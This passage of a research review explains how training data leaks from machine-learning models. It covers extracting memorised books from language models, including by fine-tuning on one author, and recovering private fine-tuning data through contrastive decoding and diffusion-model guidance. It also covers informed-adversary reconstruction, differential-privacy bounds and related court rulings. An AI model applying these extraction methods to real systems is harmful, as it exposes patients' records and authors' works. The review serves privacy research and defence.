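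Repetition only partly explains memorisation. OpenAI had removed duplicate documents before training GPT-2, and Carlini and colleagues still extracted some strings that occurred in only one document, though a string could appear many times within it. They recommend removing duplicates carefully, which they expect to reduce memorisation but not to stop every attack. Developers' choices also affect how much a model memorises. Cooper and colleagues found coverage of 49.1% for Paulo Coelho's novel *The Alchemist* in Llama 3.1, but only 3.9% and 5.8% in two models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

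### Fine-tuning on one author brings out others

Further training can also remove safeguards added after the main training. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on Haruki Murakami's novels to expand plot summaries into full passages, as a writing assistant might. They then gave the models summaries of books by 32 other authors. The models reproduced long stretches of some of these books, including single passages of more than 460 words, although neither the fine-tuning data nor the prompts contained this text.

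The text must therefore have been in the weights already. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as training on Murakami, while training on machine-written stories had little effect. Liu and colleagues think training on real books, which the models probably saw in their original training, reactivates text they stored then.

An experiment with the largest Llama 3.1 model supports this. Meta has published both the base model and the version trained to follow instructions. On English novels, Liu and colleagues recovered up to 92% of a book from the base model and between 10.5% and 24.5% from the instruction-trained one. After the instruction-trained model was fine-tuned on Murakami, they recovered between 49.7% and 80.3%.

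These percentages count any match of five words or more across 100 attempts per summary, so they look more dramatic than they are. In the tests on other authors, 76.6% of the matching words belonged to runs of only five to nine words, and 5.6% to runs of at least 50. Average coverage was 48.5%, so the long runs made up only about 3% of a typical book. Matches were much rarer in the unrelated books that Liu and colleagues used as controls. New books by the same authors would be a stricter control, since a model trained to write novels may share more short phrases with any novel. But the evidence is overwhelming for some books, such as Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, where GPT-4o's matching runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of the text.

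The same study found that the number of ratings a book had on Goodreads, a website for readers, correlated strongly with how much of it the models reproduced (0.70, where 1 is perfect), which adds to the evidence on repetition. Liu and colleagues argue that web quotations can't explain all of the extracted text, since about 90% of the extracted passages longer than 150 words had no exact copy in two huge collections of web text. But when they ignored capital letters and punctuation, only about 13% had no match. Most of the long passages could therefore have come from the web, though the rest are hard to explain unless the models had trained on whole books.

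### Extracting the fine-tuning data itself

An attacker may instead want the private data a developer used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning makes that data more likely under the new model than under the original, so comparing the two models can help identify it.

Contrastive decoding does this for text by choosing the next token for which the following difference is largest:

$$\log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_t \mid \dots) - \log p_{\text{base}}(x_t \mid \dots)$$

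Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model on medical letters, and the text so far is "The biopsy showed". The base model gives "inflammation" a probability of 0.30 and "sarcoidosis" 0.01, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.33 and 0.25. Greedy decoding from the fine-tuned model would choose "inflammation". An attacker who instead chooses the token whose probability rose by the largest factor would get "sarcoidosis", which has become 25 times as likely, while "inflammation" has become only 1.1 times as likely. The attacker has to exclude tokens that are improbable under both models, because a token that rose from one in a billion to one in a million would otherwise rank first.

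Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, attacked models fine-tuned on pairs of instructions and responses. The attacker knows all or part of either the instruction or the response and tries to recover the other. The attacker can't read the fine-tuned weights but can see the probabilities of the model's output tokens, which most of the 14 commercial services they checked provide or plan to provide. Asking the model for the missing text often fails, because one wrong word early on makes the rest of the answer depart from the training data.

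Their method, DDE, looks for points where the answer may have gone wrong. It tries other continuations from there, compares them with a base model's, and keeps the one that seems most typical of the fine-tuning data. On average, it recovered the missing text 9.96% better than asking directly and 5.73% better than an older attack. These gains are modest, so plain questions that include part of a training pair seem to account for much of the leak.

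For images, Wu, Zhang and Wu, in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024), attack models that people have fine-tuned on a few pictures, perhaps of one artist's work or one person's face. Websites host millions of these models. Their method, FineXtract, assumes that fine-tuning moves the model part of the way from its original distribution of images, $P_\theta$, towards the distribution of the private images, $q$:

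$$P_{\theta'}(x) \propto P_\theta(x)^{1-\lambda}\, q(x)^{\lambda}$$

Here $\theta'$ are the fine-tuned weights and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the model has moved. Solving for $q$ and taking the gradient of its logarithm gives

$$\nabla_x \log q(x) = \nabla_x \log P_{\theta'}(x) + \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\Big(\nabla_x \log P_{\theta'}(x) - \nabla_x \log P_\theta(x)\Big)$$

A diffusion model estimates these gradients when it removes noise, so the attacker can calculate the right-hand side from the two sets of weights. The formula extrapolates in the direction that fine-tuning moved the model. If $\lambda$ is 0.25 and fine-tuning doubled an image's relative probability, its relative probability under the private distribution is sixteen times what it was before fine-tuning.

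The attacker generates many images this way and groups the similar ones, much as Oz and colleagues grouped candidates in their attack on classifiers. Wu and colleagues point out that defences that act while the model generates images don't help against someone with the full weights. Defences that select the training data are impractical when there are only a few training images.

FineXtract uses the same starting and final weights as simulated-training reconstruction, but it doesn't replay training, so it doesn't need the batch size, learning rate or number of steps. It only works on models that can generate images, which rules out classifiers.

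### How extraction compares with reconstruction from weights

Extraction usually needs much less access to the model than reconstruction. Ahmed and colleagues used ordinary paid access to commercial models, while simulated-training reconstruction needs the final weights, the starting weights and most of the training settings. Access to the weights still helps extraction, because it makes it possible to use beam search, compute exact probabilities and run FineXtract.

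Extraction also works on a far larger scale. Nasr and colleagues recovered gigabytes of text, whereas the largest set that Tian and colleagues attacked with SimuDy had 120 images. One reason is that an attacker can extract each passage separately, while SimuDy has to find a whole set of images that together account for the change in the weights. But extraction returns only what the model has memorised well enough to reproduce, while reconstruction tries to recover every example. SimuDy recovered nearly all the images in sets of 20 or 50. A low extraction rate in a model trained on billions of documents is therefore a poor guide to the risk to a small private set.

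Extraction works best on text that appears many times in the training data. Reconstruction doesn't depend on duplicates, and Loo and colleagues found that it worked best on outliers.

An extracted passage is much easier to check than a reconstructed image, if the original is available. GPT-4.1 sometimes continued *A Game of Thrones* with the right characters and scene but in different words, which was obvious when its output was compared with the book. Reconstructed images have no equivalent of an exact 50-token match, so researchers have to judge a blurry resemblance with a score such as SSIM, which can also be high for the wrong image. Morris and colleagues used the weight change to select public passages, and could at most show that these had a similar effect on training to the original data.

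Private text is harder to check because there is no public copy to search for. An attacker can compare the text's probability under the fine-tuned model and the base model, but a model fine-tuned on hospital letters will also give an invented letter in the same style a higher probability than the base model does.

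## How much privacy is lost, and what limits the loss

An attacker can use a model fine-tuned on hospital letters to produce a convincing letter that no doctor ever wrote, so a plausible record is not in itself a privacy loss. Privacy is lost only if the attacker can infer more about the real letters with the model than from prior knowledge alone.

To measure this, someone first has to decide how close a reconstruction must be to count as a success. For a photograph, the criterion might be a maximum squared error, while for a four-digit PIN every digit has to be right. The baseline $\kappa$ is the chance that the best single guess succeeds without the model:

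$$\kappa = \max_{z_0}\ \Pr_{Z\sim\pi}\big[\ell(Z, z_0) \le \eta\big]$$

Here $Z$ is the unknown record, $\pi$ the attacker's prior, $\ell$ the measure of error and $\eta$ the largest error that counts as a success. If the secret is a four-digit PIN and all PINs are equally likely, $\kappa$ is one in 10,000. If the secret is which of two equally common illnesses a patient has, $\kappa$ is one half, so an attacker who names the right illness half the time has learned nothing.

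A model can also improve an attacker's guesses about people who were never in its training set, as the warfarin model did. To measure only the privacy lost by including one record, the prior must already include everything the attacker could learn from the other records.

### An attacker who knows every record but one

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) studies an attacker with this prior. The informed adversary has the final weights, the training algorithm and every training record except one, and tries to recover the missing record. Few real attackers know this much, but a defence that stops this attacker also stops anyone who knows less.

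For simple models, an attacker who knows every training record but one can calculate the missing record exactly. Suppose a developer fits a line $wx + b$ to three points by minimising the squared error, and gets $w = 0.5$ and $b = 0.5$. The attacker knows two of the points, $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$. At the minimum, the three errors (prediction minus correct answer) add up to zero, and so do the errors multiplied by their inputs. The two known errors are 0.5 and −1, so the third must be 0.5. The two known products are 0 and −1, so the third must be 1. Dividing the third product by the third error gives $x = 2$. The line predicts 1.5 there, which is 0.5 too high, so the correct answer was 1.

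The attack subtracts what the known records contributed, then applies the division trick from gradient inversion. Balle and colleagues proved that this works for linear and logistic regression with a bias term, whether or not the model overfits.

For neural networks, Balle and colleagues trained a reconstructor, as Maciazek and Allison later did for attackers who know none of the records. Balle and colleagues trained each shadow model on the known records plus one extra image, which the reconstructor learned to predict. In the main experiments, the attacker knew 10,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The attack counted as successful if its average squared error per pixel was less than the distance from the missing image to the most similar image the attacker already had.

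| Set-up | Error, digits | Error, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar image the attacker already had | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Standard attack | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| 1,000 known digits, or 50,000 known CIFAR-10 images | 0.0094 | 0.0039 |
| Attacker sees only the network's output scores | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Target network uses ReLU | 0.0182 | 0.0324 |
| Attacker doesn't know the starting weights | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

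The networks had barely overfitted, with accuracy on new images within one percentage point of training accuracy for digits and within five for CIFAR-10. So a small gap does not mean that individual records are safe.

Increasing the number of other images to 50,000 did not protect the missing one either, because this attacker knows all of them. But hiding the starting weights defeated the attack. In a test on digits, Balle and colleagues trained five million shadow models, 500 for each of 10,000 images, each from different starting weights, and the error did not improve. The order of the batches mattered less, and an attacker did not need to know it if the learning rate was small.

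An attacker using SimuDy, which reconstructs data by simulating training, knows no individual training example, whereas an informed adversary knows all but one. Both need the training procedure and the exact starting weights. The difference in what they know about the data probably explains much of the difference in scale. An informed adversary who knows 50,000 images has to find only one image's 3,072 pixel values, while SimuDy's largest set, of 120 images, had 368,640 unknown values. An informed adversary could also use SimuDy by fixing the known images and adjusting a single dummy image, but simulating training on all the known images would take a lot of memory.

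### Differential privacy and noisy training

If training involves no randomness, an informed adversary who has narrowed the missing record down to two candidates can always pick the right one. The adversary trains on each candidate together with the known records and checks which run ends at the real final weights. Any defence against this adversary therefore needs randomness that the adversary doesn't know.

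Differential privacy specifies how much randomness is enough. A training algorithm $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Suppose a certain kind of result occurs in 1% of training runs without Anna's record. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, it can occur in at most 2.7% of runs with her record, so an attacker who sees it learns little about her. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 2,981, and the definition puts almost no limit on how often the result occurs. The number $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions, and developers usually set it below one divided by the number of records. When $\delta$ is zero, researchers call the guarantee pure $\varepsilon$-differential privacy.

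The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). At each step, the developer:

1. puts each training example in the batch with probability $q$;
2. computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch, and shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$;
3. adds the gradients together, then adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry of the sum;
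4. updates the weights with the result.

If $C = 1$, clipping turns the gradient $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, into $(0.6, 0.8)$. Each example can then change the sum by at most 1, and with $\sigma = 2$ the noise in each entry is typically twice that size. Each step reveals a little more about the training data, so $\varepsilon$ grows with the number of steps.

The guarantee covers all the noisy gradients, so it still holds if the developer publishes every checkpoint. It also limits simulated-training reconstruction, because an attacker who replays the training can't reproduce the secret noise.

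### Turning ε into a limit on reconstruction

Balle and colleagues proved that, under pure $\varepsilon$-differential privacy, no attack can succeed with a probability greater than

$$e^{\varepsilon}\,\kappa$$

If the developer had trained on some other record instead of the target, the weights would contain nothing specific to the target, so any attack would be a guess from the prior and would succeed with probability at most $\kappa$. Putting the real record back can multiply the probability of any outcome, including a successful attack, by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. If $\delta$ is above zero, the limit on the probability of success rises by at most $\delta$.

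| Baseline guess | Limit at $\varepsilon = 1$ | Limit at $\varepsilon = 3$ | Limit at $\varepsilon = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 27% | none | none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.002% | 0.3% |

At $\varepsilon = 8$, a baseline of one in a million therefore gives an attacker at most about a 0.003 chance of success. For a four-digit number that the attacker could guess once in 10,000 attempts, the limit is about 0.3. At a baseline of one in ten, the formula gives no protection because the limit is above 1.

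The limit applies to each record separately. With 100,000 people in the training set and a limit of 0.3% for each, an attacker who targeted everyone could be right about as many as 300 of them.

A weak differential privacy guarantee can prevent reconstruction of something hard to guess, such as a whole photograph, without preventing membership inference. Balle and colleagues showed that if the attacker knows only that a record is somewhere in a ball in $d$-dimensional space, $\varepsilon$ can grow almost as fast as $d$ before reconstruction becomes likely. This result is too optimistic for real photographs, which are far more predictable than random points in a ball. They also proved that preventing exact reconstruction even when the attacker has only two candidates left requires differential privacy, because the attacker's task is then equivalent to membership inference.

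The formula $e^{\varepsilon}\kappa$ is often far too pessimistic for DP-SGD. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, calculated a limit directly from the noise. They gave the attacker all the other records, every noisy gradient and a list of candidates for the missing record. When every example is in every batch, their limit works out to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\kappa) + \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}\right)$$

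where $T$ is the number of steps and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fraction measures how clearly the target's contribution stands out from the noise after $T$ steps. With ten candidates, 100 steps and $\sigma = 10$, the limit is 39%. This noise corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 4.4 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$, for which the simple formula gives no limit. Reducing $\sigma$ to 6 raises $\varepsilon$ to about 8 and the limit to about 65%. So at $\varepsilon = 8$ there is some protection for a secret with a baseline of one in ten, but not much.

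Hayes and colleagues also built an attack that comes close to their limit, which suggests that neither the attack nor the limit can be improved much. The attack subtracts the known records' contributions from the noisy gradients, measures how well each candidate's gradient lines up with what remains, and picks the best match.

The same $\varepsilon$ does not always give the same protection against reconstruction. With $\varepsilon = 4$, 100 steps and ten candidates, the limit on the attack's success rate was 20% when each batch contained about 1% of the data and 35% when it contained about 99%. The attack succeeded 15% and 32% of the time, respectively. A developer who reports only $\varepsilon$ therefore leaves out information that matters for reconstruction.

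These limits concern the chance of an almost exact match or of picking the right candidate. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, instead set a lower bound on any attacker's average error. They divided it by the error from guessing the average record, which is the best guess from the prior alone. A ratio of 1 means the model didn't help.

The limit on reconstruction depends on how unpredictable the records are and on $\gamma$, the number of bits that training can reveal about one record. In the simplest case, a record consists of $m$ independent, normally distributed numbers with the same variance, and the ratio of the attacker's error to the error of guessing from the prior alone can't fall below $2^{-\gamma/m}$. If training reveals 10 bits about a record of 100 such numbers, the attacker's error is at least 93% of the prior-only error. With 100 bits,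 it could be as low as 50%.

The calculation is more elaborate for real images, but Bourne and Allison still obtained useful limits for four image collections at $\varepsilon$ above 10, which practitioners usually regard as weak privacy. A developer can compute the limits before training, and they don't depend on the number of weights. But they are averages over the kind of data in question, so an unusual record's exposure may exceed the limit.

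### What private training costs

Adding noise during training lowers accuracy by an amount that depends heavily on how much data the developer has. Hayes and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a large public image network on CIFAR-10. The best accuracy they reached was 93.9% without noise, 91.3% at $\varepsilon = 100$, 89.1% at $\varepsilon = 10$ and 61.9% at $\varepsilon = 1$. An attacker without a list of candidate images could reconstruct images well from the noisy gradients only once $\varepsilon$ reached somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000. A developer who is worried only about that kind of attacker could therefore protect these images with little loss of accuracy.

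Small data sets don't allow this favorable trade-off. Each step adds the same amount of noise to the sum of the gradients whatever the batch size, and the sum is then divided by the batch size, so the average is noisier for small batches. With $\sigma = 2$ and $C = 1$, the noise in each entry of the average gradient has a standard deviation of 0.2 for a batch of ten and 0.0002 for a batch of 10,000, while the average gradient before noise has a length of at most 1 for either batch.

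Noise stopped Maciazek and Allison's attack on classifiers trained on ten images, but it lowered accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. This noise corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 7 for handwritten digits and about 15 for CIFAR-10, both loose by the usual standards. The formal guarantee was also weak because $\delta$ was about 0.08, which alone would allow an attacker an extra eight percentage points of success.

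Fine-tuning language models with differential privacy also lowers their accuracy. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares two models with about a billion weights each on several tasks, including sorting news articles by topic (AG News) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (MNLI). Guessing would score about 0.33 on MNLI.

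| Model and task | No privacy | $\varepsilon = 3$ | $\varepsilon = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, AG News | 0.901 | 0.753 | 0.771 |
| Llama 3.2, MNLI | 0.795 | 0.462 | 0.483 |
| VaultGemma, AG News | 0.907 | 0.825 | 0.839 |
| VaultGemma, MNLI | 0.599 | 0.363 | 0.377 |

Relaxing $\varepsilon$ from 3 to 8 recovered very little of the lost performance, although it multiplies the simple reconstruction limit by about 150. For these two tasks, a developer who is already adding noise loses little additional performance by choosing $\varepsilon = 3$.

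Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy from the start. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), it was the largest model with public weights trained this way, and tests found no memorised text in it, exact or approximate. Its developers acknowledge that it is still less capable than models trained without noise. Its lower MNLI score before any private fine-tuning is consistent with this, though the model it was compared with differs in other ways too.

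### From a membership test to reconstruction

Differential privacy limits membership inference, and any limit on membership inference also limits reconstruction, since an attacker who can reconstruct a record accurately can tell whether it was in the training set. It would be easier for developers to prevent reconstruction while tolerating some membership inference. Large values of $\varepsilon$ allow this when records are hard to guess, but *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, November 2026) showed that it is not always possible.

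An attacker who can test whether an example was in the training set can reconstruct the data by checking every candidate, if the list of candidates is short enough. In Levi and Dagan's setting, the attacker draws up a list of $n^2/\delta$ candidates, where $\delta$ sets how often the attack may fail. The training set consists of $n$ random draws from this list. The attacker gets the trained model and tests every candidate.

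With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the list has 100 million entries. To make any false match unlikely across the whole search, the test must wrongly accept no more than about one non-member in ten billion. If it also recognises half of the real members, the attacker recovers about 500 training records and almost certainly nothing else. A membership test with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would be good in other settings, would mix those 500 records with about 100,000 false ones.

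When there are too many possible records to test, Levi and Dagan design the data so that the records fall into a manageable number of categories, each of which may contain an enormous number of possible records. Within a category, a record's values form large groups, and all the values in a group must have the same sign. The attacker adds up the model's weights for each group to find its sign, uses the signs to build one candidate record per category, and runs the membership test only on those candidates.

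For a basic kind of learning problem with a convex loss, any algorithm that learns accurately on every data distribution, using only about as many examples as learning without privacy requires, must reveal a constant fraction of its training records on some distribution.

The theorem assumes a very unusual attacker, who chooses the data distribution with the learning algorithm in mind and receives the parameter that generated the data. It also requires each record to have an enormous number of values, on the order of $10^{24}$ for 1,000 records, even ignoring constants and logarithms. Levi and Dagan stress that this is a worst-case statement, so it doesn't show that a particular model trained on particular data is vulnerable. It does rule out a general proof that accurate learning is safe from reconstruction, even for an algorithm designed to resist it, so any proof of safety would have to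 make assumptions about the data.

### Comparing realistic exposures

The attacks in the literature suit different situations, and so do the defences:

| What the attacker gets | Attacks to expect | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned weights, when the original model is public | Simulated training or a reconstructor for classifiers; comparing the two models for generators | Keeping checkpoints and the starting values of new layers private; more training data; DP-SGD |
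| Updates from federated learning | Gradient inversion | Larger batches; more local steps; secure aggregation; noise |
| Answers to queries | Training-data extraction; model inversion | Removing duplicates; returning only labels; limiting queries |
| Any of these, for a small medical data set | Any of these, with fewer records to recover | Pooling data; keeping the weights private |

Publishing fine-tuned weights gives an attacker the most to work with, because the attacker then often knows both the starting and the final weights. Developers can easily keep their random seed secret. If they write a fixed seed into public code, an attacker can recover the starting values of any new layer, which Balle and colleagues found essential to their attack. Secrecy helps less against a reconstructor such as Maciazek and Allison's, which doesn't need those values.

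Withholding checkpoints should also help. Hayes and colleagues compared an attacker who had all the intermediate gradients with one who had only the final weights, and the first attacker's errors were orders of magnitude smaller when there was little noise. Both attackers knew every training record except the target, so this isn't a direct test of SimuDy, but it suggests that the intermediate steps of training reveal much more than the final weights do.

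A larger training set weakens both SimuDy and the attack by Maciazek and Allison, but it makes almost no difference against an informed adversary. This matters if the attacker contributed most of the data, as a large hospital might in a joint project with a small clinic.

Clients in federated learning can apply most of the measures in the table themselves. Qu and Xu argue for comparing defences at a similar loss of accuracy, since a defence can otherwise look good merely because it damages the model more.

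Query access leaks less but can still expose training data. Balle and colleagues recovered digits from the output scores for only 200 images, and CIFAR-10 images from the scores for 500. The attacker again knew the starting weights and all but one of the training records, so these results show a risk in releasing precise scores but don't represent a realistic attack. For language models, extraction is the main danger, and removing repeated passages from the training data is the most direct remedy. Removing duplicates would not protect a patient whose unusual record occurs only once, and reconstruction from weights recovers that kind of record best.

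Small medical data sets are the hardest to protect, because the attacks work best with a few dozen examples and noise reduces accuracy most at that size. Maciazek and Allison point out that even a large data set can shrink to a few examples per class when one class is rare, because developers often discard most of the common class to balance the two. Their tests and SimuDy's used digits, everyday objects and faces, so it is still unknown how well these attacks work on medical scans. Until that is known, a hospital with a classifier trained on twenty patients would do better to give outsiders access to its predictions, preferably labels without scores, than to publish its weights.

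### Regulators and courts

European data protection law applies to personal data but not to anonymous information, so whether it applies to a trained model depends on whether the model counts as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy authorities. Its Opinion 28/2024, published in December 2024, rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous (EDPB, 2024). A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the personal data of people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. National authorities judge this case by case, taking into account "all the means reasonably likely to be used".

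The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* that the organisation responsible for a model has to show with evidence that attacks such as model inversion can't extract personal data. The IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* adds that developers should document how likely extraction is.

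The opinion matches the technical evidence in making the answer depend on the attacker's realistic means. For a classifier fine-tuned from a public model on 20 photographs, those means include SimuDy if the attacker has the starting weights. An informed adversary is usually not a realistic threat, but could be one if a partner organisation supplied nearly all the records. A successful attack is good evidence that a model is not anonymous, but a failed one proves little. A formal limit on reconstruction would be stronger evidence of anonymity, but the developer would still have to argue that, for example, a 0.3% chance per person is insignificant.

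A related dispute in copyright law is whether weights that can reproduce a work are themselves a "copy" of it. In November 2025, a Munich court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, while the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. The London judge held that an infringing copy must at some point have consisted of, contained or stored a copy of the work, according to Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*. Getty's appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. American courts have not yet decided the question. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect courts to find a copy only where extracting the work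 is straightforward, which they consider unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in some related cases. VaultGemma's developers say that a model does not hold a copy of its training data, but memorises attributes from which it can sometimes generate that data. On 3 November 2026, an adviser to the judges at the EU's Court of Justice recommended that they not answer whether training a language model counts as reproduction, because there was no evidence that Google had trained its model on the articles in the case, according to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026).
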